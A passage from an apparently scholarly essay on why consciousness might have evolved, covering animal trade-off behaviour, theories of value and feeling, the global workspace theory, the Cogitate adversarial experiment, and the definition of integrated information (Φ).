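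The worm *C. elegans*, which Klein and Barron do not count as conscious, has only 302 nerve cells but also makes trade-offs. Experimenters put a harmful barrier of copper or concentrated fructose between the worm and a smell that usually means food. Worms are more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or they have not eaten for a few hours. This looks much like what the crabs do. *What if worms were sentient?* (2023) therefore proposes using the worm to trace the circuitry of subjective experience one cell at a time.

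Brown and Birch do not rule out that the worm feels something, but they give its trade-offs little weight because neuroscientists know how it makes them. One pair of nerve cells detects the food smell and another pair detects fructose. Their signals reach the same cell further along the circuit, and the worm moves forward if the attraction signal is stronger and back if the danger signal is stronger. In some cases three nerve cells are enough. Hunger weakens a loop that otherwise amplifies the danger signal. The worm responds to the chemicals that touch it, and the circuit can produce this behavior without representing food, a barrier or the worm's own condition.

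A hermit crab judges a shell by its size, weight, colour and fit, using sight, touch or memory. It also takes into account how tired it is and which predators are nearby. Brown and Birch think trade-offs are better evidence of feeling when an animal combines many kinds of information into one evaluation of something in the outside world.

They also exclude trade-offs that an animal settles by an inborn rule. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs inside other insects and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for the next. Some species seem to follow an inborn rule in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met there. The rule gives nearly the best result on average, but it evolved by natural selection over many generations, and the wasp doesn't weigh the options itself.

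It is harder to say how strongly the crab's more elaborate judgement suggests that it has feelings. Brown and Birch accept, as Morsella does, that brains combine a lot of information without any experience. They add that it is unclear whether anyone has investigated if conscious experience helps people make trade-offs.

### Does pain help anyone to decide?

Pain may even make it harder to weigh options. A person who has just stubbed a toe doesn't weigh the pain against an appointment, because for a few seconds the pain crowds out everything else. In laboratory tasks, people in pain are worse at telling high tones from low ones and at remembering which letter they saw two letters ago. They are also more willing to take risks and give too much weight to stopping their current pain. A patient deciding whether to have an operation would probably choose better by looking at a scan than while in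 agony.

Brown and Birch reply that feelings may support an older and cruder way of deciding, one that pushes an animal around instead of informing it. Pain could make a rat stop drinking and attend to the cold, and do so more urgently as the cold gets worse. This would be quicker than deliberation and more flexible than a reflex. They list seven ways in which an animal might settle a trade-off, four with feeling and three without. Arranged by what the animal does, their list looks like this:

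| How the animal settles it | With feeling | Without feeling |
|---|---|---|
| One need shuts out the others | The winning need becomes the only feeling, and that feeling drives the action | One unfelt state suppresses another, as hunger dulls the worm's response to danger |
| Past outcomes have formed a habit | Past pleasures and pains shaped the habit | An unfelt reward signal shaped the habit |
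| Needs compete on one scale | The animal has several feelings at once, and the strongest wins | None listed |
| The animal deliberates | It considers its feelings along with other information | None listed |
| The animal follows an inborn rule | None listed | The wasp's rule for leaving a patch |

The gap in the third row, where Cabanac's proposal belongs, is easy to fill. Most neuroscientists who study a common scale of value treat it as a quantity in the brain that guides choice, without assuming that anyone feels it.

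### Does the brain use one scale at all?

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defends the view that the brain places every option on a single continuous scale, which records how much better one option is than another as well as which is better. Sripada deliberately leaves felt pleasure and pain aside. Value on this scale need not rise in proportion to quantity, as a tenth apple may be worth less than the first. The view therefore does not require the brain to use the simple weighted sum that fails in the bee's problem.

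Some of the evidence for a common scale of value comes from brain scans. Activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the value a person expects from food, money, attractive faces and other unlike goods, and it predicts what the person will choose. Supporters also argue that without such a scale, a brain would have to store a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods and revise them all whenever one good changed, which would soon become unmanageable.

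The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv argue against the idea that the brain decides by giving each option a value on a common scale. Brains use several systems to guide action, and these may have no scale in common. People often rely on rules of thumb that don't require valuing every option. Their preferences shift with details that should be irrelevant, which is hard to explain if each option has a fixed value. A learner can also acquire good habits without storing any values. In policy gradient learning, a method from computer science, it stores only how likely it is to take each action, and raises or lowers these probabilities according to the rewards that follow. Someone who learned rock, paper, scissors this way would end up playing each move a third of the time without storing what any move is worth.

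Sripada replies that the learned probabilities carry information about value because they earn the most on average. This reply is weak, since Sripada's own definition requires a scale to record how much better one option is. Two players could both learn probabilities of one third, one playing for pennies and the other for thousands. Sripada's better reply is that the learner has to add up the rewards that follow its actions in order to adjust the probabilities, and if those rewards include both food and safety, the total is a common currency. The animal would then use the scale while learning but need not consult it when choosing. Sripada also argues that when an animal relies on rules of thumb or competing systems, a scale of value can still settle which rule or system takes charge.

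If Sripada is right about learning, Cabanac's rats may not need to feel the cold and the sweetness together when they choose. They may only need outcomes to feel good or bad afterwards, so that they choose differently next time. But the totals in policy gradient learning are only numbers, and the method works whether or not the learner feels anything.

### When a signal becomes a goal

Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, accept that an unfelt signal could in principle guide an animal as well as a felt one, but argue that feelings later came to do something more. No animal can work out its own fitness, which depends on such things as the size of the next generation. Feelings stand in for that knowledge. Because hunger is unpleasant, an animal both learns that its condition is bad and is driven to find food. Animals came to feel pleasure and pain about the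 right things because, over many generations, those that enjoyed what was good for them left more offspring.

A signal is useless unless something in the animal can respond to it. Moncoucy and colleagues therefore think that feelings evolved together with systems for learning, memory, attention and planning, and that an animal feels a signal only when these systems use it.

Their main evidence is pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage between the cingulate gyrus and the insula, regions involved in emotion. People with this condition can tell where they are hurt but say they no longer care. They show no distress and do not ask for the harm to stop, even when it could cause lasting injury. This is better evidence than the injuries of people born without pain, because in asymbolia the damage signal reaches the brain. The patients lack the unpleasantness of pain, and with it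 the urge to protect themselves.

Even so, the brain damage may have destroyed more than a feeling. An unfelt value signal in the same region might normally drive protective behaviour, and the unpleasantness might merely accompany it. The damage would then remove both, and the patients would behave just as they do.

The account's most distinctive claim is that once pleasure motivates an animal, the animal can seek pleasure for its own sake. Sweetness once marked foods that supplied scarce energy, and now people eat sugar until it makes them ill. Animals masturbate, and people run ultramarathons and jump off cliffs with parachutes for the thrill. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They describe consciousness as a runaway process that natural selection began and that now supports behaviour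 whether or not the behaviour helps the animal survive and reproduce.

They take this as an answer to anyone who thinks that experience has no effect on behaviour. A person who orders dessert wants to enjoy a certain taste, not to stimulate opioid receptors. So, they argue, the experience explains the behaviour.

This does not follow. Thirsty people think of their goal as water, not H₂O, yet water is H₂O, and chemistry explains what it does for them. How people describe their goal does not show whether the experience does anything beyond what the brain process does. A signal can also lead an animal astray without being felt. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which was once the sea but is now often a lit hotel. Rats that seek electrical brain stimulation come closer to what Moncoucy and colleagues have in mind, because they pursue the reward signal even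 though it brings no food. But whether the rats are seeking a feeling or an unfelt signal is the question in dispute.

The comparison with a runaway process is also loose. Darwin's successors explained extravagant tails by a self-reinforcing process, in which females that prefer long tails have long-tailed sons, whom other females then prefer. A taste for sugar doesn't spread in this way, because it doesn't depend on others sharing it. It looks more like an old preference that natural selection has not had time to correct in a new environment.

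### Something worth having for its own sake

Moncoucy and colleagues describe how feelings could become goals. An argument known as the motivational regress holds that a flexible planner must have such goals. Suppose a man gathers firewood to be warm tonight, and wants to be warm so as not to freeze. If every goal had value only because it served another, his reasoning would never reach a reason to act, so some goal has to be worth having for its own sake. Natural selection could not simply make that goal "leave many descendants", because the first planners were animals already driven by hunger, fear and other drives, and they had no way to measure their success in reproducing. Instead, the planner had to experience those drives as things that plainly matter and that reasoning cannot dismiss. According to the argument, a state that matters to a creature in this way is a feeling.

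The argument makes a good case that planning needs a starting point, but a weaker case that the starting point must be felt. In the theories of learning that Sripada draws on, the regress ends with a list of basic aims, such as nourishment and safety, each with a number for its importance. Defenders of the argument would say that a number is just one more fact for the planner to consider, as a fuel gauge does not make a driver want petrol. But a car built to drive to the nearest petrol station whenever the gauge read low, unless something more urgent came up, would act on the reading without wanting anything.

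People with akinetic mutism are awake, and their eyes follow what goes on around them, but they hardly speak or move. Some who recover report that nothing had seemed to matter. These reports fit the argument, but here too the injury could have removed both the feeling and an unfelt drive.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that things matter to an animal because it has to regulate its body. It stays alive by keeping its temperature, water, blood sugar and other conditions within narrow limits, and it does most of this automatically. In Damasio's view, hunger, thirst, pain and well-being are the animal's experience of how well that regulation is going, and they prompt it to do what automatic processes cannot, such as look for water. This fits Merker's example of breathing, which people notice only when they may have to act.

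Damasio's account does not explain why thirst has to be felt. When the brain detects that the blood is too concentrated, it releases a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, and nobody feels the kidneys respond. Detecting the same change also makes a person thirsty. Damasio can explain why this information should reach the systems that plan a walk to the river, but not why it could not reach them without being felt, as it reaches the kidneys.

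Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, thinks that feelings serve their function by creating a self. He distinguishes perception, which concerns the outside world, from sensation, which concerns what is happening to the subject and how the subject evaluates it. Seeing that an apple is red is perception, while finding the red light stirring is sensation. In his account, sensations began as bodily responses, as when a simple sea creature wriggled one way in response to light and another in response to salt. Later animals kept a copy of the commands for these responses and used it to tell what was happening to them. Later still, the responses stopped reaching the muscles and became signals circling within the brain. Humphrey believes that these loops settled into complex, self-sustaining patterns that animals experience as sensations.

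Like Lacalli, the philosopher Jerry Fodor worried that a mind without consciousness might do just as well, and Humphrey quotes him calling consciousness "chronically unemployed". Humphrey answers by asking what people would lack if all their senses worked like blindsight. Patients with blindsight feel that their correct guesses have nothing to do with them. One patient, known as DB, was astonished by his own success. Humphrey argues that if hearing, touch and pain were all like this, there would be no self left to own them. An animal with sensations, by contrast, matters to itself, he says. It then realises that others of its kind probably matter to themselves too, and can understand them by imagining itself in their place.

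Blindsight is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because these patients keep all their other experiences and nobody has observed what happens to the self when every sensation goes. It is also unclear how mattering to oneself helps an animal survive. Humphrey himself believes that most animal species have no such sensations, yet those animals still flee, feed and defend themselves. The social benefit is more specific, since an animal that can predict its companions has an advantage. But prediction requires an accurate model of what others will do, and an animal might model itself and its companions accurately without feeling anything.

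### Feelings and other animals

The philosopher Kristin Andrews and her co-author Noam Miller propose that consciousness had a social function from the start, rather than gaining one late in its evolution. In their view, feelings held groups together. An animal that felt comfortable near its companions and distressed when alone would stay with them and so gain protection.

Animals do seem to weigh company against danger. According to *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, fish balance staying near a companion against avoiding a place where they receive electric shocks. But grouping alone does not require comfort or distress. Simulated fish form realistic schools if each one avoids getting too close to its neighbours, heads the same way and closes the gap when it falls behind. The proposal is stronger for animals that stay attached to particular individuals through long separations, because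 fixed rules about distance cannot explain such attachments, though an unfelt reward for being with the right companion might.

The economists Bidner and Francois, in *Why Are We Conscious?* (2025), accept that experience does nothing to produce the behaviour that goes with it. They argue that experience could evolve anyway, because describing one's inner life helps one find a good partner.

In one mathematical model, creatures work in pairs, and each is by nature either a cooperator or a non-cooperator. Every creature does better with a cooperative partner, but also does better by not cooperating itself. Creatures also differ in how rich their inner lives are, from no experiences to many distinct ones, and a richer inner life uses more energy. Cooperators and non-cooperators have different experiences in the same situation. A cooperator might "see red" when it watches another creature being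 cheated, while a non-cooperator sees red only when it is cheated itself.

In this model, creatures can't observe each other's inner lives, but they can describe their own, and they pair up at random with others who give the same kind of description. A non-cooperator can pose as a cooperator, but must first learn what a cooperator's inner life is like, which takes more effort the richer that inner life is. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing strategy, cooperators always describe themselves truthfully and non-cooperators pose whenever it benefits them. Over generations, whichever type does better becomes more common.

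An invented example shows how this works. Suppose two cooperators get 5 each and two non-cooperators get 2 each. In a mixed pair, the non-cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator 1. Without inner lives, no one can tell the types apart, so the cooperators die out and everyone ends up with 2. Now suppose that posing costs 3. When half the population are cooperators, a cooperator gets 5 or 1 with equal chances, an average of 3. A non-cooperator who poses gets 10 or 2, an average of 6, and has 3 left after paying for the pose. The types do equally well, so both survive. Richer inner lives make posing more expensive and change the balance:

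| Cost of posing | Share of cooperators in the long run | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No inner life, so nothing to describe | None | 2 |
| 3 | Half | 3 |
| 4 | Three quarters | 4 |
| 5 | All | 5 |

Natural selection favours each step towards a richer inner life as long as the step uses less energy than the extra payoff is worth, which here is 1. Selection for a richer inner life stops when posing lowers a poser's payoff by 5, because there are no non-cooperators left to keep out. If posing lowered it by less than 2, the posers would drive out the cooperators, and an inner life would bring no benefit.

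The example also relies on a condition that Bidner and Francois prove is necessary for anything beyond the most basic consciousness. A non-cooperator must gain more from a cooperative partner than a cooperator does (here, 8 versus 4). Posing then becomes more tempting as cooperators become more common, which keeps both types in the population. Without this condition, one type disappears and there is no further reason for inner lives to become richer.

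The model also explains why experience is private. If others could observe it directly, they would recognise cooperators without any descriptions, and nobody would gain by having more of it. But the model fits almost any degree of consciousness, because it can predict inner lives of any richness if the costs are set to suit. It implies that consciousness arises only in species that cooperate with non-relatives and can tell one another about their experiences. That would probably exclude hermit crabs and bees, and might exclude most mammals. Many people would find it easier to believe that a dog with a broken leg is in pain than that pain evolved so that animals could tell one another about it.

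The model would also work if the inner life were not felt. It requires private states that differ between cooperators and non-cooperators, that a creature can report, and that take others effort to learn about. Brain states in the model already differ between the two types, because the types behave differently. A creature that could report those states directly would attract the same partners whether or not it felt them. And if experience does shape the reports, as Bidner and Francois say it must for selection to act on it, then it has more effect than they assume at the outset.

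## Did consciousness evolve to share information across the brain?

In Bidner and Francois's model, an inner life benefits a creature because the creature can describe it to others. But people can also remember what they are conscious of, reason about it and change their plans because of it. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that all these abilities depend on one mechanism that shares information across the brain. His global workspace theory has become one of the most widely tested accounts of consciousness, and many of its supporters think consciousness evolved to share information in this way.

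### A rustle in the grass

Baars held that specialised processes do most of the brain's work, many of them at the same time. One recognises faces, for example, and another tracks where the body is. At any moment, a single coalition of these processes gets its results into the global workspace, which can hold very little but makes its contents available to all the other processes.

In 1998 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this idea into a claim about nerve cells. In *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) describes the workspace as a network of cells with long fibres, spread over the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain and other regions that combine information. He cites a review of decades of research on connections between areas of the macaque cortex. About 66% of all pairs of areas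 are directly connected, compared with 92% of pairs within a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

Suppose something rustles in the grass near a woman picking berries. Her auditory system registers it along with the wind and the birdsong, while other parts of her brain guide her hand and keep her balanced. If the rustle is very faint, it causes a little activity that soon fades, and in Dehaene's terms the signal is subliminal. If the rustle is loud enough but she is busy counting berries, the signal may stay in her auditory system, where it is preconscious. She may still notice it when she finishes counting. If the rustle is loud enough and she is free to attend to it, the signal enters the workspace.

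Dehaene calls this entry "ignition". Workspace cells send signals back to the cells that excited them, so activity that is strong enough begins to sustain itself. This feedback makes the result all or nothing. Suppose a group of cells feeds 8 units of activity back to itself whenever its activity is at least 5, and otherwise feeds back nothing. A sound that supplies 4 units leaves the group at 4, and the activity disappears when the sound stops. A sound that supplies 6 units sets off the feedback, and the group stays at 8 after the sound stops.

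Once the rustle has ignited the workspace, processes outside hearing, such as memory, planning and speech, can use it. She remembers the snake she saw here last week, plans a way back to the path, and tells the child behind her to watch out.

### What sharing would be good for

Dehaene says that consciousness "evolved to break this modularity", meaning the separation between specialised processes. On this view, broadcast lets an animal combine abilities that evolved separately, and so deal with situations for which it has neither an instinct nor a habit. The woman's brain only needed hearing to reach the workspace and speech to receive from it, not a special connection between rustles and warnings to children.

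Connecting 30 processes directly to one another would take 30 × 29 = 870 one-way routes. With a workspace, each process needs only one route in and one out, or 60 in total. But the macaque cortex already has direct connections between most pairs of areas, so saving on wiring is unlikely to be the main benefit. A more plausible benefit is that the workspace can pass on a combination that has never come up before, whereas a direct route does only what evolution or practice has shaped it to do.

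Dehaene, Changeux and Michel Kerszberg tested the idea in 1998 with a computer simulation of the Stroop test, in which people see a word such as "blue" printed in green and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is a habit that interferes with naming the colour. The simulated network could do routine tasks using only its specialised processes. When the task changed and the network began to make errors, its workspace units became active and went through different patterns of activity until one of them suppressed the word and amplified the colour. With practice, the specialised processes took over and the workspace units became inactive until the next error.

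Similarly, early brain scanning studies by the psychologist Michael Posner and the neurologist Marcus Raichle found strong activity in the prefrontal and cingulate cortex when people began learning a task, which disappeared once the task became automatic. William James wrote in 1890 that consciousness "sinks to a minimum" in "rapid, automatic, habitual action". We would expect both observations if consciousness is for situations without a routine.

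The simulation shows that a workspace can help a network find a new solution, but not that conscious experience helps, because nobody supposes that the network felt anything as it searched.

### Why conscious processing is slow

If the workspace held two unrelated messages at once, the systems that received them could not match up the parts that belonged together. A woman whose planning system received "snake", "child", "left" and "right" at once would not know which way to run. Dehaene therefore thinks that when one content ignites the workspace, the cells that would represent anything else are inhibited. One content can still have many parts. People can be conscious of a speaker's face, voice and words together because these belong to one person.

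In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), a collection of statements by supporters of five theories, Dehaene estimates that each ignition leads to activity lasting about 100 to 200 milliseconds, which would allow at most five to ten contents a second. Ignition also takes time to begin, so the reflex that pulls a burnt hand off a stove is under way long before a signal could have gone through the workspace.

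This bottleneck explains why people who have to respond to two signals in quick succession are slower to respond to the second. The second signal waits in a sensory buffer until the workspace is free. Dehaene says his theory would be in doubt if an experiment showed that people can experience two incompatible contents at once.

The bottleneck also limits which animals could benefit from a workspace. An animal that used it for every action would be too slow to escape a fast predator. A workspace is worth having only if reflexes and habits handle most of what the animal does, and if the animal meets new situations often enough for slow but versatile problem-solving to outweigh its disadvantages, including the energy it uses.

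### Looking for ignition

To find out what changes in the brain when a person becomes conscious of something, experimenters need stimuli that people sometimes see and sometimes miss. One way to create them is masking, which Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene used in 2007. They showed a digit for 16 milliseconds and then, after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds, surrounded its location with letters for 250 milliseconds. People usually saw the digit only when the delay was longer than about 50 milliseconds.

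Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp showed two stages. Early activity in visual areas grew steadily as the delay increased. From about 270 milliseconds after the digit appeared, activity spread across frontal, parietal and temporal areas, and this later activity tracked the sudden change in what people said they saw. That is the pattern of ignition, although changing the delay also changed the stimulus.

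The attentional blink avoids this problem. People watch items flash past in the same place and try to pick out two of them. If the second comes within about half a second of the first, they often miss it, though they would easily see it on its own. When Claire Sergent and Dehaene asked people to rate the second item's visibility on a continuous scale, they hardly used the middle, reporting that they either saw it about as well as usual or did not see it at all.

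In 2005, Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene compared brain activity when people saw the second item, a word, and when they missed it. The first visual responses were intact even when people missed the word. Brain activity diverged at around 270 milliseconds, after which several brain events occurred only for words that people saw. Later work by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues supports the idea that competition for the workspace causes the attentional blink. They varied only whether people consciously saw the first item, and this determined whether people had trouble with the second.

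Pieter Roelfsema's group looked for ignition in single cells by showing macaques a dot so faint that they only sometimes saw it. Cells in two visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. Cells in the prefrontal cortex ignited when the monkeys reported a dot, even on trials when there was none.

All these experiments compare what people or monkeys report with what they do not report. Some of the late activity could therefore come from deciding on a report and preparing to give it. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues point out that frontal activity is weaker in studies that require no response. To separate experience from report, researchers have to record from people looking at things that are plainly visible but irrelevant to their task.

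### The two theories go head to head

The Cogitate Consortium tested the workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure that its supporters place mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed beforehand which results would count for or against each theory (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*). Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

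Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested 256 people. Of these, 120 lay in a brain scanner, 102 had their brain's magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, facing left, right or forward, for half a second, one second or a second and a half. In each block, they watched for two specific targets. When these were a face and an object, for example, the letters and letter-like shapes were visible but irrelevant to the task.

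The analysts trained a computer program to tell from brain activity which kind of picture a person was looking at. If the program could do this from an area's activity, whatever the person's task, they took it as a sign that the area represents what the person sees. They also looked at how long areas stayed active and which areas had synchronized activity.

| What the researchers examined | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
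|---|---|---|
| Where the picture can be read from brain activity | Predicted the prefrontal cortex. This held for the category of picture and mostly failed for its orientation | Predicted the back of the cortex, with no gain from adding prefrontal activity. This held |
| How long the activity lasts | Predicted a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it vanishes. Only the first occurred | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible. This held for category but not for orientation |
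| Which areas work in step | Predicted a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects. This failed on the agreed measure and held on another | Predicted a lasting link between early and later visual areas. This failed |

Using electrodes at the back of the brain, the program could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy for roughly as long as the picture lasted. Using prefrontal electrodes, it was about 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. It could also identify which way a face was turned using the electrodes at the back, again with about 95% accuracy, but not using the prefrontal ones.

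The missing second burst was the most serious failure for the workspace theory. When a blank screen replaces a picture, a person's experience changes, so new information should enter the workspace. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none responded at both its beginning and its end in the way the theorists had predicted. The analysis was able to detect this pattern, since it found it in ten electrodes in visual areas.

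The most serious failure for the rival theory, integrated information theory, was that the study found no lasting link between visual areas, because the theory holds that the connections within a network determine what it experiences. But only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the study could have missed a lasting link. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who replied on behalf of the theory, took the results as a whole to support their view that the back of the cortex is enough for experience.

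Workspace theorists defended their theory in Naccache, Sergent and colleagues (2025), *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*. They stress that pictures set off a burst of prefrontal activity even when they were irrelevant to the task, which partly answers the worry that such activity only reflects reporting. They add that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing, the theory's main subject. They are right about this too, but it does not explain why there was no such burst when the pictures vanished.

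One explanation is that people did not notice the pictures vanish. In their plan for a follow-up test, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) write that the workspace theory now predicts a second burst only if the subject is aware of the change, and they treat this prediction as a weak commitment. They also note that a surprise memory test in the original experiment suggests that people were aware of the pictures throughout. The workspace theorists had also expected prefrontal activity to die down between the two bursts, but they now expect the workspace to keep actively representing a picture for as long as a person is conscious of it. These revisions may be correct, but they make it harder to count the first result as a test of the current theory.

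In the follow-up, researchers will disturb the prefrontal cortex of macaques with electrical stimulation, and that of mice with light that silences cells, while the animals watch or listen. If the workspace theory is right, this should change how well the researchers can read the stimulus from the parietal cortex, another part of the proposed workspace. If integrated information theory is right, they should still be able to read it from areas at the back of the brain.

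Even a clear result would not settle which of the field's theories is right. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, argues that the measurements are a bigger problem than the theories, since several theories make the same predictions about where activity should occur. These experiments also do not show what broadcast does for an animal. Participants in the Cogitate experiment only had to spot targets and did not have to use what they saw to solve a new problem.

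### Is it felt, or only available?

Ferrante and colleagues assume that people who see a face also experience which way it is turned. Dehaene thinks that people experience much less than they seem to. A workspace theorist could therefore explain the failure to find orientation in the prefrontal cortex by saying that people were conscious of a face but often not of its orientation, which did not matter to their task.

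Block argues the opposite, that people experience more than they can access. His main evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They could name only about four of the twelve, although many said they had seen them all. But if a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know in advance which row it would be, they must have held information about at least nine letters when the tone sounded. Block thinks they experienced all or almost all of the letters but could bring only a few into the workspace.

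Dehaene thinks the other letters were preconscious and the tone brought one row into consciousness. He can support this with experiments in which people saw a faint stimulus they would otherwise have missed because their attention was drawn to it hundreds of milliseconds after it appeared. These experiments show that experience can come later than the stimulus, but not that people experience nothing of the letters they are never asked about. Reports can't settle that question, because anything a person reports has already been accessed.

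A theory from the neuroscientist Victor Lamme would explain how experience could go beyond access. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second. This sweep occurs even under anaesthesia. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, which lets the brain group edges and colours into a single object, such as a snake among the stalks. Lamme thinks these local loops are enough for experience, and that only attention, memory and report need the wider loops that involve the frontal cortex. In the paper by Mudrik and colleagues, he concedes that the dispute has become "almost a matter of taste", because each side uses a different criterion for consciousness.

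The evolutionary explanation depends heavily on the choice of criterion. If Lamme is right, natural selection favoured the loops that produce experience because they helped animals organise what they saw. Broadcast would then explain how animals came to use their experiences more flexibly, but not why they had experiences at all.

Workspace theorists such as Dehaene and Changeux answer that what people experience as a conscious state simply is the global availability of information. If so, selection for broadcasting information across the brain was also selection for experience. Dehaene illustrates this with a car's fuel warning light. A driver who notices the light is conscious of it and the car is not, which Dehaene attributes to how each uses the information. In the car, the information stays in one circuit. He thinks a machine would have something like human consciousness if any of its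 systems could use the information and it also kept track of its own knowledge and errors.

People who think that such a car would still feel nothing will not accept that experience is just the availability of information. The experiments on ignition cannot persuade them, because both sides already agree that those experiments identify when information becomes available.

### Animals without a cortex

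Another objection is that a workspace in the cortex may have appeared long after the first experiences. Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge that all five theories they present focus on the cortex, unlike Merker's. Newen and Montemayor object that such theories cannot account for basic arousal, the alarm they regard as the oldest kind of experience. And if the children with hydranencephaly whom Merker met enjoy music and familiar company, they do so with almost none of the network Dehaene describes.

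Dehaene replies that ignition and broadcast matter, and that other species can achieve them with different anatomy. Crows lack the layered cortex of mammals, yet experiments by Andreas Nieder and colleagues found signs in the birds' brains of a threshold like the one for ignition in people. According to Fitch and colleagues, activity in a region of the crow's forebrain correlates with whether the bird reports a stimulus. Dehaene holds that the basic mechanisms of conscious access are the same in humans and other animals, though only humans can fill the workspace with the nested ideas that language and mathematics require.

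This reply works well for birds, but not for Merker's children. Dehaene lists the brainstem among the places where information remains unconscious, because its cells are cut off from the workspace. He therefore has to say either that the children's smiles express nothing they feel, or that the little cortex some of them have is enough for a workspace. If the workspace's location does not matter, as the reply implies, then the Cogitate experiment, which tested where it is in the human brain, also provides weaker evidence for or against the theory.

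Consciousness may also have evolved for another purpose and been used for broadcast only later. Lacalli, in *The function(s) of consciousness*, suggests that experience first evolved to let memories of past harm restrain an animal's appetites. An overall view of the kind a workspace provides might have been a second benefit, in the lineage that led to reptiles, birds and mammals. Merker's midbrain and Klein and Barron's interface would fit the same order of events. Both bring information together in one place so that an animal can choose an action. Neither has to send the result to every other process, so early animals could have benefited long before their descendants evolved broadcast.

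### Which tasks would fail without it?

Researchers widely agree that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible, but this explains little without specifying what an animal could not do if it lacked consciousness. Lacalli suggests that consciousness may widen the range of things an animal can do, and that it may let an animal change its behaviour within moments, whereas evolution changes instincts over many generations. But he grants that neither benefit passes his own test, since unconscious mechanisms might provide both equally well.

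Workspace theorists do make some specific predictions. In 2001 Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache predicted that conscious intentions would influence how the brain processes stimuli that people never see. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene confirmed this a year later, when they showed that the effect of an unseen stimulus depends on whether people are attending at the time. Dehaene and Naccache also predicted that a person who never sees a stimulus should not be able to use it to control how the brain processes that same stimulus. A berry picker who does not consciously hear the rustle might startle at it, but she could not decide to listen more closely.

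Simon van Gaal has since found that unseen signals can influence whether people hold back an action or switch to another task, both of which had seemed to require conscious control. Dehaene replies that the effects are tiny and could come from a brief burst of prefrontal activity too weak for ignition. He may be right, but if workspace theorists can explain any success with unseen stimuli this way, no result will count against their theory. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how large an effect such a burst can have. A small effect also matters more to evolution than to a laboratory test, because consciousness would add less if an unconscious process could do the job nearly as well.

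None of these predictions tests the main evolutionary claim, that broadcast lets an animal combine separate abilities the first time it needs to. Researchers could test this by teaching an animal two things on separate occasions, such as that a tone signals food in a certain box and that the box has become dangerous. An animal that can combine them should hesitate when it next hears the tone, without further training. If this depends on broadcast, interrupting broadcast should leave the animal able to use each lesson alone but not both together. Researchers could start with the methods that Gibbons and colleagues plan to use on the prefrontal cortex, but that region also helps animals to plan and to hold things in mind, so an animal that failed after researchers silenced it might have lost one of those abilities instead.

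## Does natural selection favour integrated brains?

Global workspace theory offers an answer to what consciousness does for an animal. Integrated information theory, its rival in the Cogitate experiment, does not, because it defines consciousness by how a system is put together rather than by what the system does. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory in 2004. Some of its supporters have since argued that natural selection would tend to produce brains that are conscious by its definition anyway, and they have tested the idea by evolving tiny artificial brains on a computer.

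### What Φ measures

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) start from experience and ask what a physical system must be like to have it. An experience is a single whole. Someone who sees the word HONEYMOON does not have one experience of HONEY and a separate one of MOON. An experience is also specific, since having it rules out countless others. They infer that a conscious system must itself be a whole, whose parts constrain one another so tightly that describing each part alone would not fully describe the system. Φ (phi) is the theory's measure of this integration.

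To calculate Φ, a theorist divides the system into parts, replaces the signals that cross between parts with random noise, and calculates how much less the system's present state then constrains its past and future. Φ is the loss at the division where this loss is smallest. The exact formulas are complicated and have changed between versions of the theory, but a made-up network of two units, each either on or off, shows the principle.

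At every step, unit X takes Y's previous value, and Y takes the opposite of X's previous value. If both start off, X is off for two steps, on for two, off for two, and so on, which could make a muscle contract and relax in turn. The pair's present state determines its next state. If noise replaces the link from Y to X, the next value of X is random, and two next states are possible instead of one. Replacing the link from X to Y with noise does the same to Y. The pair is integrated because cutting either link makes its next state less certain.

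In a feed-forward network, signals run only from input to output. A theorist can always divide such a network into earlier and later units and put noise into any signals running from the later units back to the earlier ones. Since there are no such signals, this cut changes nothing, and Φ is zero however large the network is.

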